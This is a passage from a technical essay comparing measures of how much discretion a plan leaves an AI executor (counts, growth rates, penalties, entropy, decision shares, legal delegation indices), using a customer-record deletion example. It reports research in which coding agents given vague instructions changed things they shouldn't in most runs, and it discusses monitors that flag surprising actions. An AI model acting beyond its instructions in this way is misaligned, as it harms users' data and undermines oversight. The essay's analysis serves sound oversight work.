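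Islam and colleagues compared the main methods for doing this on 3,345 plans from 46 domains used in planning competitions. Methods that search for the version of a plan with the fewest ordering constraints did considerably worse than methods that group steps into blocks or replace parts of the plan. The first group did worse because it had to keep the plan's existing dependencies between steps. It also returned nothing for a substantial share of the plans. The researchers caution that how much a higher flex score helps in practice depends on the domain.

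An approver has reason to want the opposite, because nobody has checked that every order allowed by a plan in ordinary English reaches the goal. In formal planning, a partial-order plan is valid only if every order it allows does so, which means the extra freedom can't spoil the result as the planner has defined it. When a written plan doesn't fix the order of two steps, either order may be fine, or the author may not have thought about it.

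### Plans that can go on forever

Some plans contain loops, such as "check the inbox and answer requests until the team tells you to stop". Such a plan doesn't limit the length of a run, so it allows infinitely many runs. Polyvyanyy, Solti and colleagues (2018) point out in *Monotone Precision and Recall Measures for Comparing Executions and Specifications* that the number of allowed runs is a useless measure here, because it is the same for every plan that allows infinitely many, however strict the plan is.

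They use the growth rate instead. Let $N_n$ be the number of compliant runs with exactly $n$ steps. The rate is the value that

$$\frac{\log_2 N_n}{n}$$

approaches as $n$ grows (strictly, its limit superior, which exists even when the values keep oscillating). Mathematicians call this the topological entropy. Despite the name, it involves no probabilities.

Suppose an executor either reads or writes a file at each step, and the plan forbids two writes in a row. A compliant sequence of $n$ steps either ends in a read, which can follow any compliant sequence of $n-1$ steps, or ends in a read and then a write, which can follow any compliant sequence of $n-2$ steps. So

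$$N_n = N_{n-1} + N_{n-2}$$

with $N_1 = 2$ and $N_2 = 3$. This is the Fibonacci rule, and it gives 144 sequences of length ten, against 1,024 without the restriction. Each count is eventually about 1.618 times the one before, so the rate is $\log_2 1.618 = 0.694$ bits per step. Without the restriction it is 1 bit per step.

There is a shortcut that avoids the recurrence. Draw the plan as a diagram of states and make a table of how many actions lead from each state to each other state. For a plan whose states can all reach one another, the growth factor is the largest eigenvalue of that table. Here the states are "may write" and "just wrote", and the table is

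$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has 1.618 as its largest eigenvalue.

A small difference in the rate can mean a very large difference in the number of runs. At 100 steps, the ban on consecutive writes allows about one sequence in 1.4 billion.

A big weakness of the rate is that it ignores anything that happens only once. Suppose the executor carries out Plan A and then enters the endless loop of reads and writes. The 6,000 versions of Plan A multiply every count by 6,000, which adds $12.55/n$ to the rate. After 1,000 steps that is 0.013 bits per step, and in the limit it is zero, so the freedom to delete 5,000 customers' records wouldn't affect the score.

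Polyvyanyy and colleagues give two systems that both have a rate of exactly 1, although one allows strictly more runs than the other. Adding a restriction never raises the rate, so the rate passes the restriction test, but a restriction that rules out some runs may leave it unchanged.

They fix this by adding a special action that leads from the end of every run back to the start, so runs follow one another in an endless chain. They prove that the rate of the chained runs rises whenever the set of runs grows. The rates for their pair become 1.29 and 1.58.

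The repaired rate works for finite plans too. If a plan allows $N$ runs of $k$ steps each, the rate is $\log_2 N / (k+1)$, which is 3.14 for Plan A, 0.65 for Plan B and 2.49 for Plan C. This ranks them in the same order as set size does, so Plan C still looks looser than Plan B. The rate also has a new problem, which is that it depends on the length of the plan. Adding two fixed steps to Plan A, such as writing a line in a log before and after the work, lowers its rate to 2.09. Plan A would then look tighter than Plan C, though the extra steps haven't settled any of its open choices.

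### Comparing a plan with its recorded runs

Polyvyanyy and colleagues developed the repaired rate to measure precision. If $m$ is a measure of the size of a set of runs, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{m(\text{runs in both the model and the log})}{m(\text{runs in the model})}$$

For models with a limited number of runs, $m$ can be the number of runs. For other models, they use the growth factor of the chained runs. In their example of a login process, the loosest of three models has a growth factor of 2.521. The runs it shares with one of the logs have a growth factor of 1.128, so the model's precision for that log is 1.128/2.521, or 0.447.

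The choice of $m$ greatly affects the result. One of the login models allows only two runs, and a certain log contains one of them. The model's precision is 0.5 by counting and 0.881 by growth factors. A precision of 0.9 computed from growth factors therefore doesn't mean that the executor has used 90% of what the model allows.

Polyvyanyy and colleagues also tested nine older precision measures. In at least one case, each measure did not fall when the researchers added behavior to a model, or did not rise when they removed unused behavior. An approver who relied on such a measure could loosen a plan and see its score stay the same or even improve. One of the nine, ETC precision, belongs to a family of measures still in use, for example in *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department* (2026).

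Precision by counting is easy to work out for the three versions of the deletion plan. Suppose the executor behaves exactly as it does in tests, where it never chooses the no-recent-purchase reading or the outside store. The expected precision is then:

| Plan | After 300 recorded runs | After 10,000 recorded runs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.26 | 1.00 |

After 300 runs, Plan B appears to fit the executor's behavior more closely than Plan C does. From a little more than 400 runs onward, Plan C appears to fit better. By then the executor has used more of the 1,000 notices, while Plan B stays at a third because the executor uses only two of its six options.

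The final ranking is sensible only by coincidence, because precision does not take Plan B's danger into account. Plan B would have the same precision if the harmless reading were the one the executor never chose. Precision also fails the trust test, since the log comes from the executor's own behavior. The approver can still learn from it how much of the plan's freedom the executor has never been observed to use.

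### Putting a price on each blocked option

Dräger and colleagues account for unequal options directly by putting penalties on blocked actions. In their method, called permissive controller synthesis, a multi-strategy gives the controller a set of allowed actions in each state instead of a single one. The software looks for the multi-strategy with the lowest total penalty among those that guarantee a required property, whichever allowed actions the controller takes and whatever the environment does.

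In their robot example, the robot must reach its destination in at most 5 moves on average, and each blocked move adds a penalty of 1. The best multi-strategy blocks only one move, a step back north from one of the locations, so its total penalty is 1. If the limit is 16 moves instead of 5, the robot can also be allowed to go north, and the total penalty falls to 0. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* studies the same trade-off in games without chance, allowing as many behaviors as possible while keeping the cost of reaching a target within a limit.

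The same method applies to the deletion plan. Suppose the company sets a penalty of 10 for each reading of "obsolete" that a plan blocks, 5 for blocking the outside store, and 0 for blocking a wording. Plan A blocks nothing and scores 0. Plan B blocks 999 wordings and also scores 0. Plan C blocks two readings and the outside store, so it scores 25. Unlike with set size, a higher score means a stricter plan. Scoring the plans this way removes the reversal, because Plan C is now the strictest and Plan B is no stricter than Plan A.

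An approver can use the requirement too. If the requirement is that the executor never wrongly deletes a customer, Plan C meets it and Plans A and B don't. But the plan that meets it with the lowest total, 20, blocks only the two harmful readings. Plan C is therefore stricter than it needs to be, unless the company has some reason to avoid the outside store. Finding the plan with the lowest total is easy with three choices, but Dräger and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

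There are also two ways to add up the penalties. The static total adds the penalties in every state of the model, including states the executor may never reach. If the model had separate states for "backed up internally" and "backed up outside", and Plan C blocked the same two readings in both, its static total would be 45 instead of 25, even though Plan C never lets the executor reach the second state.

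The dynamic total avoids this by counting only the penalties the executor would meet along the way. It is the highest average sum of penalties that any compliant behavior can produce. But it can fail the restriction test. For example, a plan that requires the closed-accounts reading only if the backup went to the outside store has a dynamic total of 20. If we add a rule that the backup must go to the internal store, the executor never reaches the two blocked readings and the total drops to 5, so the stricter plan looks looser. The static total correctly rises from 20 to 25.

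Someone also has to choose the penalties, and very small ones can change the ranking. If the company assigned even 0.03 points to each blocked wording, Plan B would score about 30 for its 999 blocked wordings and again look stricter than Plan C. A penalty meant to be zero therefore has to be exactly zero when many options share it.

Equal penalties also hide differences in how much damage each option could do. A plan that blocks only the flagged-duplicates reading gets a penalty of 10, and so does a plan that blocks only the no-recent-purchase reading, but the first leaves 5,000 customers' records at risk and the second leaves 200. Penalties proportional to the damage would distinguish the two plans, but someone would first have to estimate the damage from each reading.

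## How unpredictable the executor is within the plan

A count gives the same weight to a reading of "obsolete" that the executor adopts nearly every time and to one it has never adopted. Entropy weights each option by its probability. If the executor picks option $i$ with probability $p_i$, the entropy of the choice in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The term $-\log_2 p_i$ is the surprise of option $i$, so entropy is the average surprise, weighted by probability. In tests, the executor takes the closed-accounts reading 98% of the time (a surprise of 0.03 bits) and the flagged-duplicates reading 2% of the time (5.64 bits). The entropy is 0.14 bits. The no-recent-purchase reading never occurs, so by convention it adds nothing.

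Suppose an auditor wants to know which reading the executor used in each of 1,000 runs and can ask only yes-or-no questions. If each question can cover many runs at once, about 142 questions are enough on average. If the executor chose evenly among the three readings, the auditor would need about 1,585. *Strategies, Credences, and Shannon Entropy* (2025) states that entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely, when it equals the logarithm of their number. So once the world's responses are fixed, the entropy of runs within the compliant set cannot exceed the set's size in bits.

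### Separating the executor from the world

A run also contains observations, and an erratic mail server makes runs unpredictable whatever the executor does. The chain rule, a standard identity, splits the total uncertainty in two:

$$H(\text{run}) = \sum_t H(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) + \sum_t H(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The first sum is uncertainty about how the world responds, and the second is uncertainty about what the executor does next, so only the second measures discretion. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) also separate an agent's own actions from what tools and users return.

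Each history $h_t$ stops at the latest observation because later observations can reveal the executor's choice. Suppose the database reports how many records it deleted. That number shows which reading the executor chose, so conditioning on the full list of observations would leave no uncertainty in the choice. Conditioning only on earlier observations keeps the 0.14 bits. This version is called causal entropy, and it is never lower than the version that conditions on all observations. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (2021) uses causal entropy to make a controller's behavior unpredictable within fixed rules.

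Entropy is defined for a probability distribution over runs, not for a single run. *Reactive Control Improvisation* (2018), which describes how to design controllers that act randomly without breaking their specification, likewise treats randomness as a property of a system's distribution of behaviors. To score a plan by entropy, an approver therefore needs a probability for every compliant run, and a written plan doesn't include these.

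### Whose probabilities to use

An approver could treat every compliant run as equally likely, use the executor's habits in tests, or assume the most unpredictable behavior that the plan permits. The scores in bits are:

| Plan | Every run equally likely | Habits in tests | Most unpredictable behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.55 | 10.11 | 12.55 |
| B | 2.58 | 0.14 | 2.58 |
| C | 9.97 | 9.97 | 9.97 |

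Treating the compliant runs as equally likely only measures how many there are, and it predicts behavior poorly. If the outside store had four regions to choose from and the internal store had one location, this assumption would give an 80% chance that the backup goes outside, merely because the outside store has more options.

The executor's habits in tests add information, but a score based on them can hide a serious risk. Plan B still allows the reading that wrongly deletes 5,000 customers' records, yet it looks almost settled because it scores about a seventieth of what Plans A and C score. That reading doesn't affect the score because the executor has never used it in a test.

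An executor that deleted those 5,000 customers in 98% of its runs and took the harmless reading in the rest would also score 0.14 bits under Plan B, and one that deleted them every time would score zero. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) defines an instruction as ambiguous when some of the solutions that fit it would be unacceptable to the person who wrote it. A language model draws its solution from its own distribution, which may not match that person's preferences. Entropy measures how spread out that distribution is, but not how much of it falls on solutions the person would reject.

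The probabilities could also be the approver's own. *Strategies, Credences, and Shannon Entropy* calculates entropy from an observer's subjective probabilities, so the result measures what the observer doesn't know. An approver who had never seen the tests might think the three readings equally likely and score the choice at 1.58 bits. A colleague who had seen the tests would read the same plan and score the choice at 0.14 bits.

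One could also ask the executor how likely it is to choose each option. There is little direct evidence on whether this would work, but a related result isn't encouraging. Lin and colleagues recorded agents running on four models for up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. That confidence was about whether the agent would succeed, not about which option it would choose.

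Estimating the executor's habits from a small log makes the executor look more predictable than it is. With 300 test runs, the observed frequencies can give at most $\log_2 300 = 8.23$ bits for the wording of the notice, because at most 300 of the 1,000 wordings can appear. The true figure is 9.97 bits. Plan C would therefore look tighter after a short test than after a long one.

### Werner's control entropy

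The idea of measuring a plan by its entropy is older than language models. Werner introduced the control entropy of plans in *Planning and Uncertainty* (1991) and restated it in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025). He was studying groups of agents that must cooperate while knowing only part of what the others intend.

Werner defines a strategy as a complete rule that gives an action for every state of information the agent could be in. A partial plan $S$ is then a set of strategies, any of which might be guiding the agent. Its control entropy is

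$$H(S) = -\sum_{\pi \in S} p(\pi) \log p(\pi)$$

where $p(\pi)$ is the probability that the agent is following strategy $\pi$. Where there are no probabilities, the corresponding measure is the logarithm of the size of the set. Werner wanted a measure of how uncertain control is in an organization of many agents, or equivalently how much someone would learn by finding out which strategies the agents were following. He presents the formulas as preliminary steps in that direction.

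The conditional version applies to two agents. If agent 1 has the partial plan $S_1$ and agent 2 has $S_2$, the uncertainty that remains about agent 2 once we know agent 1's strategy is, on average,

$$H_{S_1}(S_2) = -\sum_{\pi \in S_1} p(\pi) \sum_{\theta \in S_2} p_\pi(\theta) \log p_\pi(\theta)$$

where $p_\pi(\theta)$ is the probability that agent 2 follows $\theta$ when agent 1 follows $\pi$. Suppose one agent deletes the obsolete records and a second agent archives copies of them, and each has the same 98% and 2% habits. If the second agent always adopts the first one's reading, its conditional entropy is zero and the pair has 0.14 bits in total. If they choose independently, the pair has 0.28 bits, and in about 4% of runs the archive won't match the deletion.

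Control entropy is computed over strategies rather than runs. Suppose a plan doesn't specify what to do if the internal store is full, and the executor is equally likely to be disposed to wait, use the outside store or ask. These dispositions add 1.58 bits to the control entropy, but if the store never fills up, they add nothing to the entropy of the runs. An approver would probably want to count them, because the store might fill up next month. However, a log contains only situations that have already come up, so nobody can use it to estimate $p(\pi)$ for the others.

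Werner also gives a formula for the uncertainty about the future that remains when one agent's strategy is completely fixed and only the other agents' actions are unknown. This separates the executor's part of the uncertainty from everyone else's.

### The most unpredictable behavior a plan permits

An approver can work out how unpredictable the executor could be without breaking the plan, instead of guessing at its habits. Savas, Ornik and colleagues solved a version of this problem in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018). They model the world as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each one, and the chance of each next state. The task is a logical formula such as "never enter a red square, and eventually reach the green square and stay there". Their algorithm looks for the behavior with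 the highest entropy among those that complete the task with at least a required probability.

High entropy is desirable in some applications, such as a robot on a security mission whose route should be hard to predict. An approver can also calculate the maximum entropy and treat it as an upper limit on how unpredictable the executor can be.

The entropy of a whole run is the sum over states

$$H = \sum_s \xi_s L(s)$$

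where $\xi_s$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ and $L(s)$ is the entropy of the next step from there. In the example with one internal location and four outside regions, an executor that picked evenly at each step would use the outside store half the time. Its entropy would be 1 bit for the store plus half of 2 bits for the region, or 2 bits. The most unpredictable executor goes outside 80% of the time, which gives 0.72 bits for the store and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 bits for the region. That makes 2.32 bits, which is $\log_2 5$. In a similar example from Savas and colleagues with three possible paths, the best behavior splits the first choice two-thirds to one-third, so that each path has the same probability.

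#### Restrictions and predictability

Savas and colleagues tested how restrictions affect predictability by giving an agent five tasks on a grid. The first was to reach a target square while avoiding red squares. Each later task added another square that the agent had to visit on the way. An observer who knew the task and all the probabilities tried to follow the agent by asking yes-or-no questions about each move, such as whether it had gone to a particular neighboring square.

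As the tasks became more restrictive, the maximum entropy fell, and so did the average number of questions the observer needed. The observer needed far fewer questions for the two strictest tasks than for the others, because those two forced the agent onto an S-shaped route with little time to spare. All five tasks limited expected time to 33 steps.

Time limits restrict behavior too. On another grid, an agent that had to finish in the minimum expected time of about 14 steps took only the shortest paths, but with 60 steps it used many different routes. An approver who gives the executor more time may therefore leave more of its behavior undetermined, even if the task stays the same.

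#### Why the maximum can be unbounded

Suppose a plan allows the executor to check the customer table as many times as it likes before deleting anything. After each check, the executor stops with probability $\delta$ and otherwise checks again. It makes $1/\delta$ checks on average, and the entropy is

$$H = \frac{-(1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta) - \delta\log_2\delta}{\delta}$$

The entropy is 2 bits if $\delta$ is 1/2 and 4.69 bits if $\delta$ is 1/10, and it keeps rising without limit as $\delta$ gets smaller. But at $\delta = 0$ the executor never stops checking, so its behavior is fully predictable and the entropy is zero. This means no value of $\delta$ gives a maximum. Savas and colleagues call the maximum entropy unbounded in this case, and infinite when an agent can stay forever among states where it still has a choice of route. The maximum is finite only if every loop in which the agent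 could stay forever offers neither a choice of route nor a way out.

Their remedy is to limit the expected time. With a limit of 10 checks on average, the maximum is 4.69 bits; with 100 it is 8.08, and with 1,000 it is 11.41. The last figure is nearly as high as Plan A's 12.55 bits, even though the checks only read data. The schedules and budgets in Drexler's open agency model would supply such a limit, but the score would then depend heavily on how loose they were.

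Savas and colleagues also count chance in the world as part of the entropy. On a randomly generated process with 200 states, their method beat one that randomized only the agent's actions, because it also made use of chance in the environment. This is an advantage for a robot that wants to be hard to follow, but it isn't discretion. An approver can leave the world's part out by working backward from the end of the run:

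$$V(h) = \log_2 \sum_{a \in P(h)} 2^{\,\mathbb{E}[V(h,a,o)]}$$

Here $V$ is zero for a finished run, and the average in the exponent is over what the executor might observe after taking action $a$. The value at the start of the run is the highest entropy that the executor's own choices can produce. If the world always responds the same way, $V(h)$ is the logarithm of the number of ways to finish the run, so the first and last columns of scores are identical for Plans A, B and C.

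### Finding where the discretion lies

The executor's entropy is a sum over steps, so an approver can look at each step separately. For the deletion plan, the table lists the entropy calculated from the executor's behavior in tests, with the maximum in brackets.

| Step | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 0 (0) |
| Deletion | 0.14 (1.58) | 0.14 (1.58) | 0 (0) |
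| Notice | 9.97 (9.97) | 0 (0) | 9.97 (9.97) |

This is much more useful than the totals. A zero in brackets means the plan settles the step, so the approver can skip it. Any other value marks an open choice that someone should review, starting with the steps where a mistake would do the most harm.

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, applied this kind of analysis to a public log of a multinational company's purchasing, from purchase request to payment, which covers 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events. For each state of a case, they used the share of times each next step followed as that step's probability in the entropy formula.

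Much of the process was routine. For example, a purchase request led to a purchase order 99% of the time. The entropy of the next step was highest after changes to an approval (3.19 bits, equivalent to about nine equally likely options), cancelled goods receipts (2.96 bits) and changes to a delivery indicator (2.88 bits). The uncertainty was therefore concentrated at approvals and exceptions, where a mistake could easily be expensive.

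Small uncertainties also add up over a case. Six steps with half a bit of uncertainty each total 3 bits, the same as a choice among eight equally likely runs. Pal and Bhattacharya measured the effect with a gate that sends a step to a person if the state is too rare in the log, its entropy is too high, or too much money is involved. With an entropy limit of 2 bits, 72.2% of steps ran without a person, but only 49.6% of cases did so from start to finish. With a limit of 1.5 bits, the figures were 53.3% and 7.1%.

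The big difference between the two limits comes from a few states that many cases pass through. In the part of the log that Pal and Bhattacharya held back for testing, 33 states with entropies between 1.5 and 2 bits accounted for only 13.4% of the decisions, but 69.1% of cases passed through at least one of them. The researchers then simulated an agent that always took the most common next step. With the 2-bit limit, the agent matched the recorded step 63.7% of the time when it acted alone, and it completed only 16.1% of cases with no help and no mismatch.

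These entropies describe how the company's cases were recorded and do not measure the freedom of an AI executor. People handled many of the cases. The most uncertain states were mainly ones that people handled, and the log doesn't contain everything they knew. Some next steps, such as a vendor creating a debit memo, weren't the company's choice. An entropy of 3 bits after an approval change therefore mixes differences between cases, the actions of outsiders and real discretion, and the log can't separate them. Pal and Bhattacharya point out that the log doesn't come from agents. Their results are better evidence about where a vague plan would need more detail than about how an AI system would behave there.

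The gate also gives a strange result for the customer records. With a 2-bit entropy limit, a person would have to review the wording of the notice in Plan A, but the deletion would go through, because even three equally likely readings come to only 1.58 bits. The gate's check on the money involved might stop the deletion, but that check does not use entropy.

### Variety within a single run

Some monitoring tools calculate a different quantity with a similar name. Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, distinguishes action entropy, the variety of action types in the recorded runs, from trajectory entropy, the variety of complete sequences of steps. Only trajectory entropy resembles the entropy of compliant runs.

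Trajectory entropy and action entropy differed widely in Arigbabu's test of an agent that writes study plans. Every run recorded the same five steps in the same order: assess the learner, choose modules, build a schedule, design the assessment and write the response. The trajectory entropy was therefore zero, but the action entropy was $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, because the five steps were all different. A fully scripted run can thus have a high action entropy, and a longer script of distinct steps would have a higher one.

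By this measure, Plans A, B and C all score 1.58 bits, because each has three different steps. The opposite error is also possible, since an executor that did everything through a single tool for running commands would have an action entropy of zero, although it could run any command.

Trajectory entropy avoids the problem with scripts, but it depends on how the tool labels the steps. If the only labels are "backup", "delete" and "notify", all three plans score zero. It also mixes tasks together unless the approver separates them. In Arigbabu's synthetic runs, an agent that planned before executing had a trajectory entropy of 1.80 bits, but those runs covered six tasks, so some of the variety may come from the tasks. Arigbabu doesn't treat a high or low value of either measure as good or bad in itself, and uses them to find changes in behavior that someone should inspect.

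### How entropy does on the four tests

Maximum entropy passes the restriction test for the same reason that the count does, but entropy estimated from the executor's behavior in tests fails it. Suppose again that the outside store has four regions. The executor always uses the internal store, so the choice of location contributes 0 bits. If the company bans the internal store, the executor must pick a region, and if it picks each one equally often, the score rises by 2 bits. The executor has become harder to predict even though the plan is stricter.

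Every version fails the harmless-variety test. When the approver uses the executor's habits, the wording of the notice makes up nearly 99% of Plan A's score, an even larger share than in the count. Weighting the options by probability made this worse because it reduced the contribution of the choices that matter, while the executor still chose evenly among the notices. Treating all polite notices as the same action would help, as it did for the count, but the approver would again have to decide what matters.

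Entropy also fails the disaster test. Suppose the executor switched from the harmless reading to the no-recent-purchase reading in 1% of runs. The average number of customers wrongly deleted per run would rise from 4 to 54, but Plan B's entropy would rise only from 0.14 to 0.22 bits. Allowing about 57 more wordings for the notice would raise Plan C's entropy by the same amount.

The executor's habits, as measured in tests, are the only information here that a count doesn't already contain, but an approver can't rely on them if the executor might change or behave differently in tests. Maximum entropy requires no trust in the executor, but in the deletion example it equals the count.

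After approval, a monitor can use the tested habits to calculate the surprise of each action just before the executor takes it, and hold back actions with high values. The flagged-duplicates reading would have a surprise of 5.64 bits. The average that the approver saw did not reveal the possibility of the no-recent-purchase reading, which has never occurred. Its surprise therefore has no upper limit, and a monitor that stopped the executor before the deletion would save 5,000 customers' records.

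## The share of consequential decisions made during execution

Set size and entropy both let the wording of the notice swamp the choice of records, because neither uses the approver's view of what matters. Another measure starts from that view. The approver lists the consequential decisions in the task, meaning the choices whose options lead to results the approver would value differently, and works out what share of them the plan leaves to the executor. If $D$ is the list and $D_P$ contains the decisions on it that plan $P$ leaves open, then

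$$\text{share} = \frac{|D_P|}{|D|}$$

The customer-record task has four consequential decisions, if we assume that the company minds customer data leaving its own systems:

| Decision | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to back up before deleting | settled | settled | settled |
| Whom to notify | settled | settled | settled |
| Which records to delete | open | open | settled |
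| Where the backup goes | open | open | settled |
| **Share left to the executor** | 2/4 | 2/4 | 0/4 |

Most people would rank the plans this way. Plan C gets the lowest score, and Plan B gets no credit for specifying the exact text of an email. The wording isn't on the list of consequential decisions, so a plan that allowed a million different wordings of a polite notice would score the same as a plan that allowed one. The share therefore passes the harmless-variety test, but only because someone has already done the difficult job of writing that list.

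### What belongs on the list

One way to make "consequential" precise is to define the stakes of a decision $d$ as the gap between the best and worst results its options could lead to:

$$s_d = \max_x v(x) - \min_x v(x)$$

Here $v(x)$ is the value the approver places on the result of option $x$. The approver then lists every decision whose stakes exceed some threshold.

The definition requires a set of options for each decision, and the approver has to imagine options that the plan rules out. If we considered only the options that the plan allows, every settled decision would have one option and therefore no stakes. The list would then contain only open decisions, and every plan that left anything consequential open would score 100%. "Whom to notify," for example, is on the list only because an executor without instructions might have emailed every customer.

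The list of decisions one could imagine has no natural end. Plan A also rules out deleting the whole database and posting the backup on a public website, and counting those two decisions would lower its share from 2/4 to 2/6 without any change to the plan. A planner could exploit this by padding a plan with decisions that nobody would have got wrong.

Different people would also write different lists. A database administrator may see no difference between the internal and outside stores, while the company's lawyers may see a big one. If the administrator writes the list, it will omit the backup location, and Plans A and B will score 1/3 instead of 2/4. If the executor writes it, the share fails the trust test.

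It is also better to judge the stakes before the run than after it. Before the run, the choice of which records to delete is consequential because one option would delete 5,000 customers by mistake. After a typical run, a reviewer sees that the executor deleted only closed accounts and nobody complained, so the choice may look like a detail. But a lucky result doesn't make a decision unimportant, and only the earlier judgment is available when the approver has to accept or reject the plan. Reviews after the run are still useful for finding decisions that nobody thought to list, which the approver can add before judging the next plan.

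The approver also needs to use the same list for every version of a plan. Suppose Plan A also settled three decisions that arise only under the no-recent-purchase reading, such as whether to warn those customers first. The list would have seven decisions and the plan would score 2/7, or 29%. If the company then banned that reading, those three decisions would never arise. An approver who dropped them from the list would score the plan 2/4, or 50%, even though it had become stricter. With a fixed list, a restriction can only close decisions, so the share passes the restriction test.

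But the share fails the disaster test even with a fixed list. A plan that allows only the two milder readings of "obsolete" and a plan that allows all three both leave the choice of records open. If the backup location is open too, both plans score 2/4, although the worst mistake affects 200 customers under the first plan and 5,000 under the second.

### How many decisions is "which records to delete"?

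Suppose 10,000 records might be obsolete. The choice of records could count as one decision or as 10,000, one for each record. With the second method, Plan A leaves 10,001 of 10,003 decisions to the executor, and the share made during execution rises from 50% to 99.98%.

The change can also reverse a ranking. Compare a plan that leaves only the choice of records open with a plan that leaves everything else open:

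| Decisions left open | "Which records" as one decision | One decision per record |
|---|---|---|
| Only which records to delete | 1/4 = 25% | 10,000/10,003 = 99.97% |
| Everything except which records to delete | 3/4 = 75% | 3/10,003 = 0.03% |

The number of decisions depends on how the executor chooses to work, which the approver may not know in advance. Plan A allows at least two methods. If the executor writes a single database query, it chooses a definition of "obsolete", and that definition determines how all 10,000 records are classified. If a language model instead reads the records one at a time and judges each of them, it makes 10,000 decisions, some of which may be inconsistent with others.

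#### Weighting by stakes

Weights can help. Let $s_d(P)$ be the gap between the best and worst results among the options that plan $P$ still allows, and divide the total by the stakes of the whole task:

$$\text{weighted share} = \frac{\sum_d s_d(P)}{\sum_d s_d}$$

Suppose the company measures harm in wrongly deleted customers. The choice of records has stakes of 5,000. The company might judge that skipping the backup is as bad as wrongly deleting 1,000 customers, notifying the wrong people as bad as deleting 100, and using the outside store as bad as deleting 50. The stakes of the whole task are 6,150, and Plan A leaves 5,050 of them open, or 82%. If the company banned the no-recent-purchase reading, the open stakes would fall to 250 of 6,150, or 4%. Unlike the plain share, the weighted share changes when the disastrous option is ruled out.

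The share also stays at 82% after the split into 10,000 decisions. Suppose 5,000 of the records belong to customers the company wants to keep, including the 200 that the database wrongly flags as duplicates. The decision about each of these 5,000 records has stakes of 1 and the other decisions have none, so the total stakes are still 5,000.

This works only because the harms add up. Suppose that losing any customer's record by mistake obliges the company to report the incident, and that reporting does as much harm as losing 1,000 records. If the choice of records counts as one decision, its stakes are 6,000 and Plan A's share is 85%. If it counts as 5,000 separate decisions, each has stakes of 1,001 when the executor gets all the others right, because one mistake would trigger the report. The stakes then total about five million, and the share is 99.98% again. The approver can avoid this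 by assessing the stakes of linked decisions together, but has to know which decisions are linked.

The backup and the deletion are also linked, since a backup helps little unless the executor deletes something it shouldn't. An approver who has worked out these figures already knows that 5,050 customers' worth of harm is at stake under Plan A. That number seems more useful than the 82% share, which would drop to 0.5% if the list included a settled decision with stakes of a million customers.

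#### A fixed set of questions

Another solution is to ask the same few questions about every step. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how coding agents handle vague instructions on tasks such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. It varies what the instructions reveal about the action, the object it applies to, and whether it touches a contained system or a shared one where mistakes spread. These three factors come from a US access control standard, where they and the requester's identity determine whether a request is authorized.

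The three steps of the deletion plan would then give nine questions. Plans A and B each leave two open, which records to delete and the backup setting, so they score 2/9, while Plan C scores 0/9. The choice of records counts as one question however many records there are. The questions don't suit every job. For a press release, for example, they wouldn't cover the wording, which is the most consequential decision.

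Ji and colleagues also give a reason to care about the stakes of each open question. They wrote 32 versions of the instructions for each of 69 tasks, keeping the environment and the correct action the same across each task's versions. They ran five combinations of agent and model with confirmation prompts turned off, and a program compared the system before and after each run. In 55.8–67.8% of runs, the agent changed something it shouldn't have or did more than the task needed. The abstract reports this as a share of all runs, but the introduction reports it as a share of the runs in which the agent acted, so the true overall rate may be lower. Vague descriptions of the object caused most of the wrong-target errors. Wording that placed the operation on a shared production system barely reduced the agents' willingness to act. An approver who leaves a high-stakes decision open can't assume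 that the executor will treat it more carefully than a trivial one.

### How political scientists measure discretion in laws

Legislatures have the approver's problem on a larger scale. A law never settles everything, and the agency that carries it out decides the rest. The US Supreme Court has sometimes adopted what legal scholars call the "transmission belt" theory, in which Congress supplies an algorithm and the executive branch only finds out which facts apply. Under that theory the agency has nothing to choose, as with the instruction for what to do if the backup store is full. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, object that many laws give agencies real policy choices with little or no guidance.

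They measured those choices in a book published the same year, *Delegating Powers*. Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *The Constraining Power of the Purse*, describe the calculation. Epstein and O'Halloran took 257 significant US laws passed up to 1992 and worked from summaries in *Congressional Quarterly*, a publication that covers Congress. For each law, they found the share $r$ of major provisions that delegate significant policy discretion to the executive branch. They also drew up 14 kinds of procedural constraint, such as time limits, spending limits, reporting requirements, public hearings and appeals, and found the share $c$ of the 14 that appears anywhere in the law. The index is

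$$\text{discretion} = r - rc = r(1-c)$$

A law with 20 major provisions, 12 of which delegate, and 7 of the 14 kinds of constraint would score 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The index runs from 0 to 1. Twenty-five of the laws score 0 because they delegate nothing, and two score 1 because every provision delegates and they contain no constraints. In *Data and Postwar Trends* (1999), the book's chapter on this index, Epstein and O'Halloran admit that they had to rely partly on individual judgment and wrote systematic coding rules to limit it.

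The delegation ratio $r$ is close to the share of decisions left open, except that it counts provisions instead of decisions. The decision share has no counterpart to the constraint ratio, which reflects the idea that an agency with a deadline, a budget and a duty to report has less freedom than one without them, even if the same choices are open to both.

We can apply the index to the deletion plan by counting each of its three steps as a provision. In Plans A and B, the backup and the deletion leave something important to the executor, so $r = 2/3$. The notice to the team is a kind of reporting requirement, so $c = 1/14$, and both plans score 0.62. Plan C scores 0. But this scoring is generous, because the coders were looking for provisions that grant authority, and "delete the obsolete records" grants none. It only leaves a word undefined. A strict coder would find no delegation and score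 all three plans 0, including the two that put 5,000 customers at risk.

#### What the critics found

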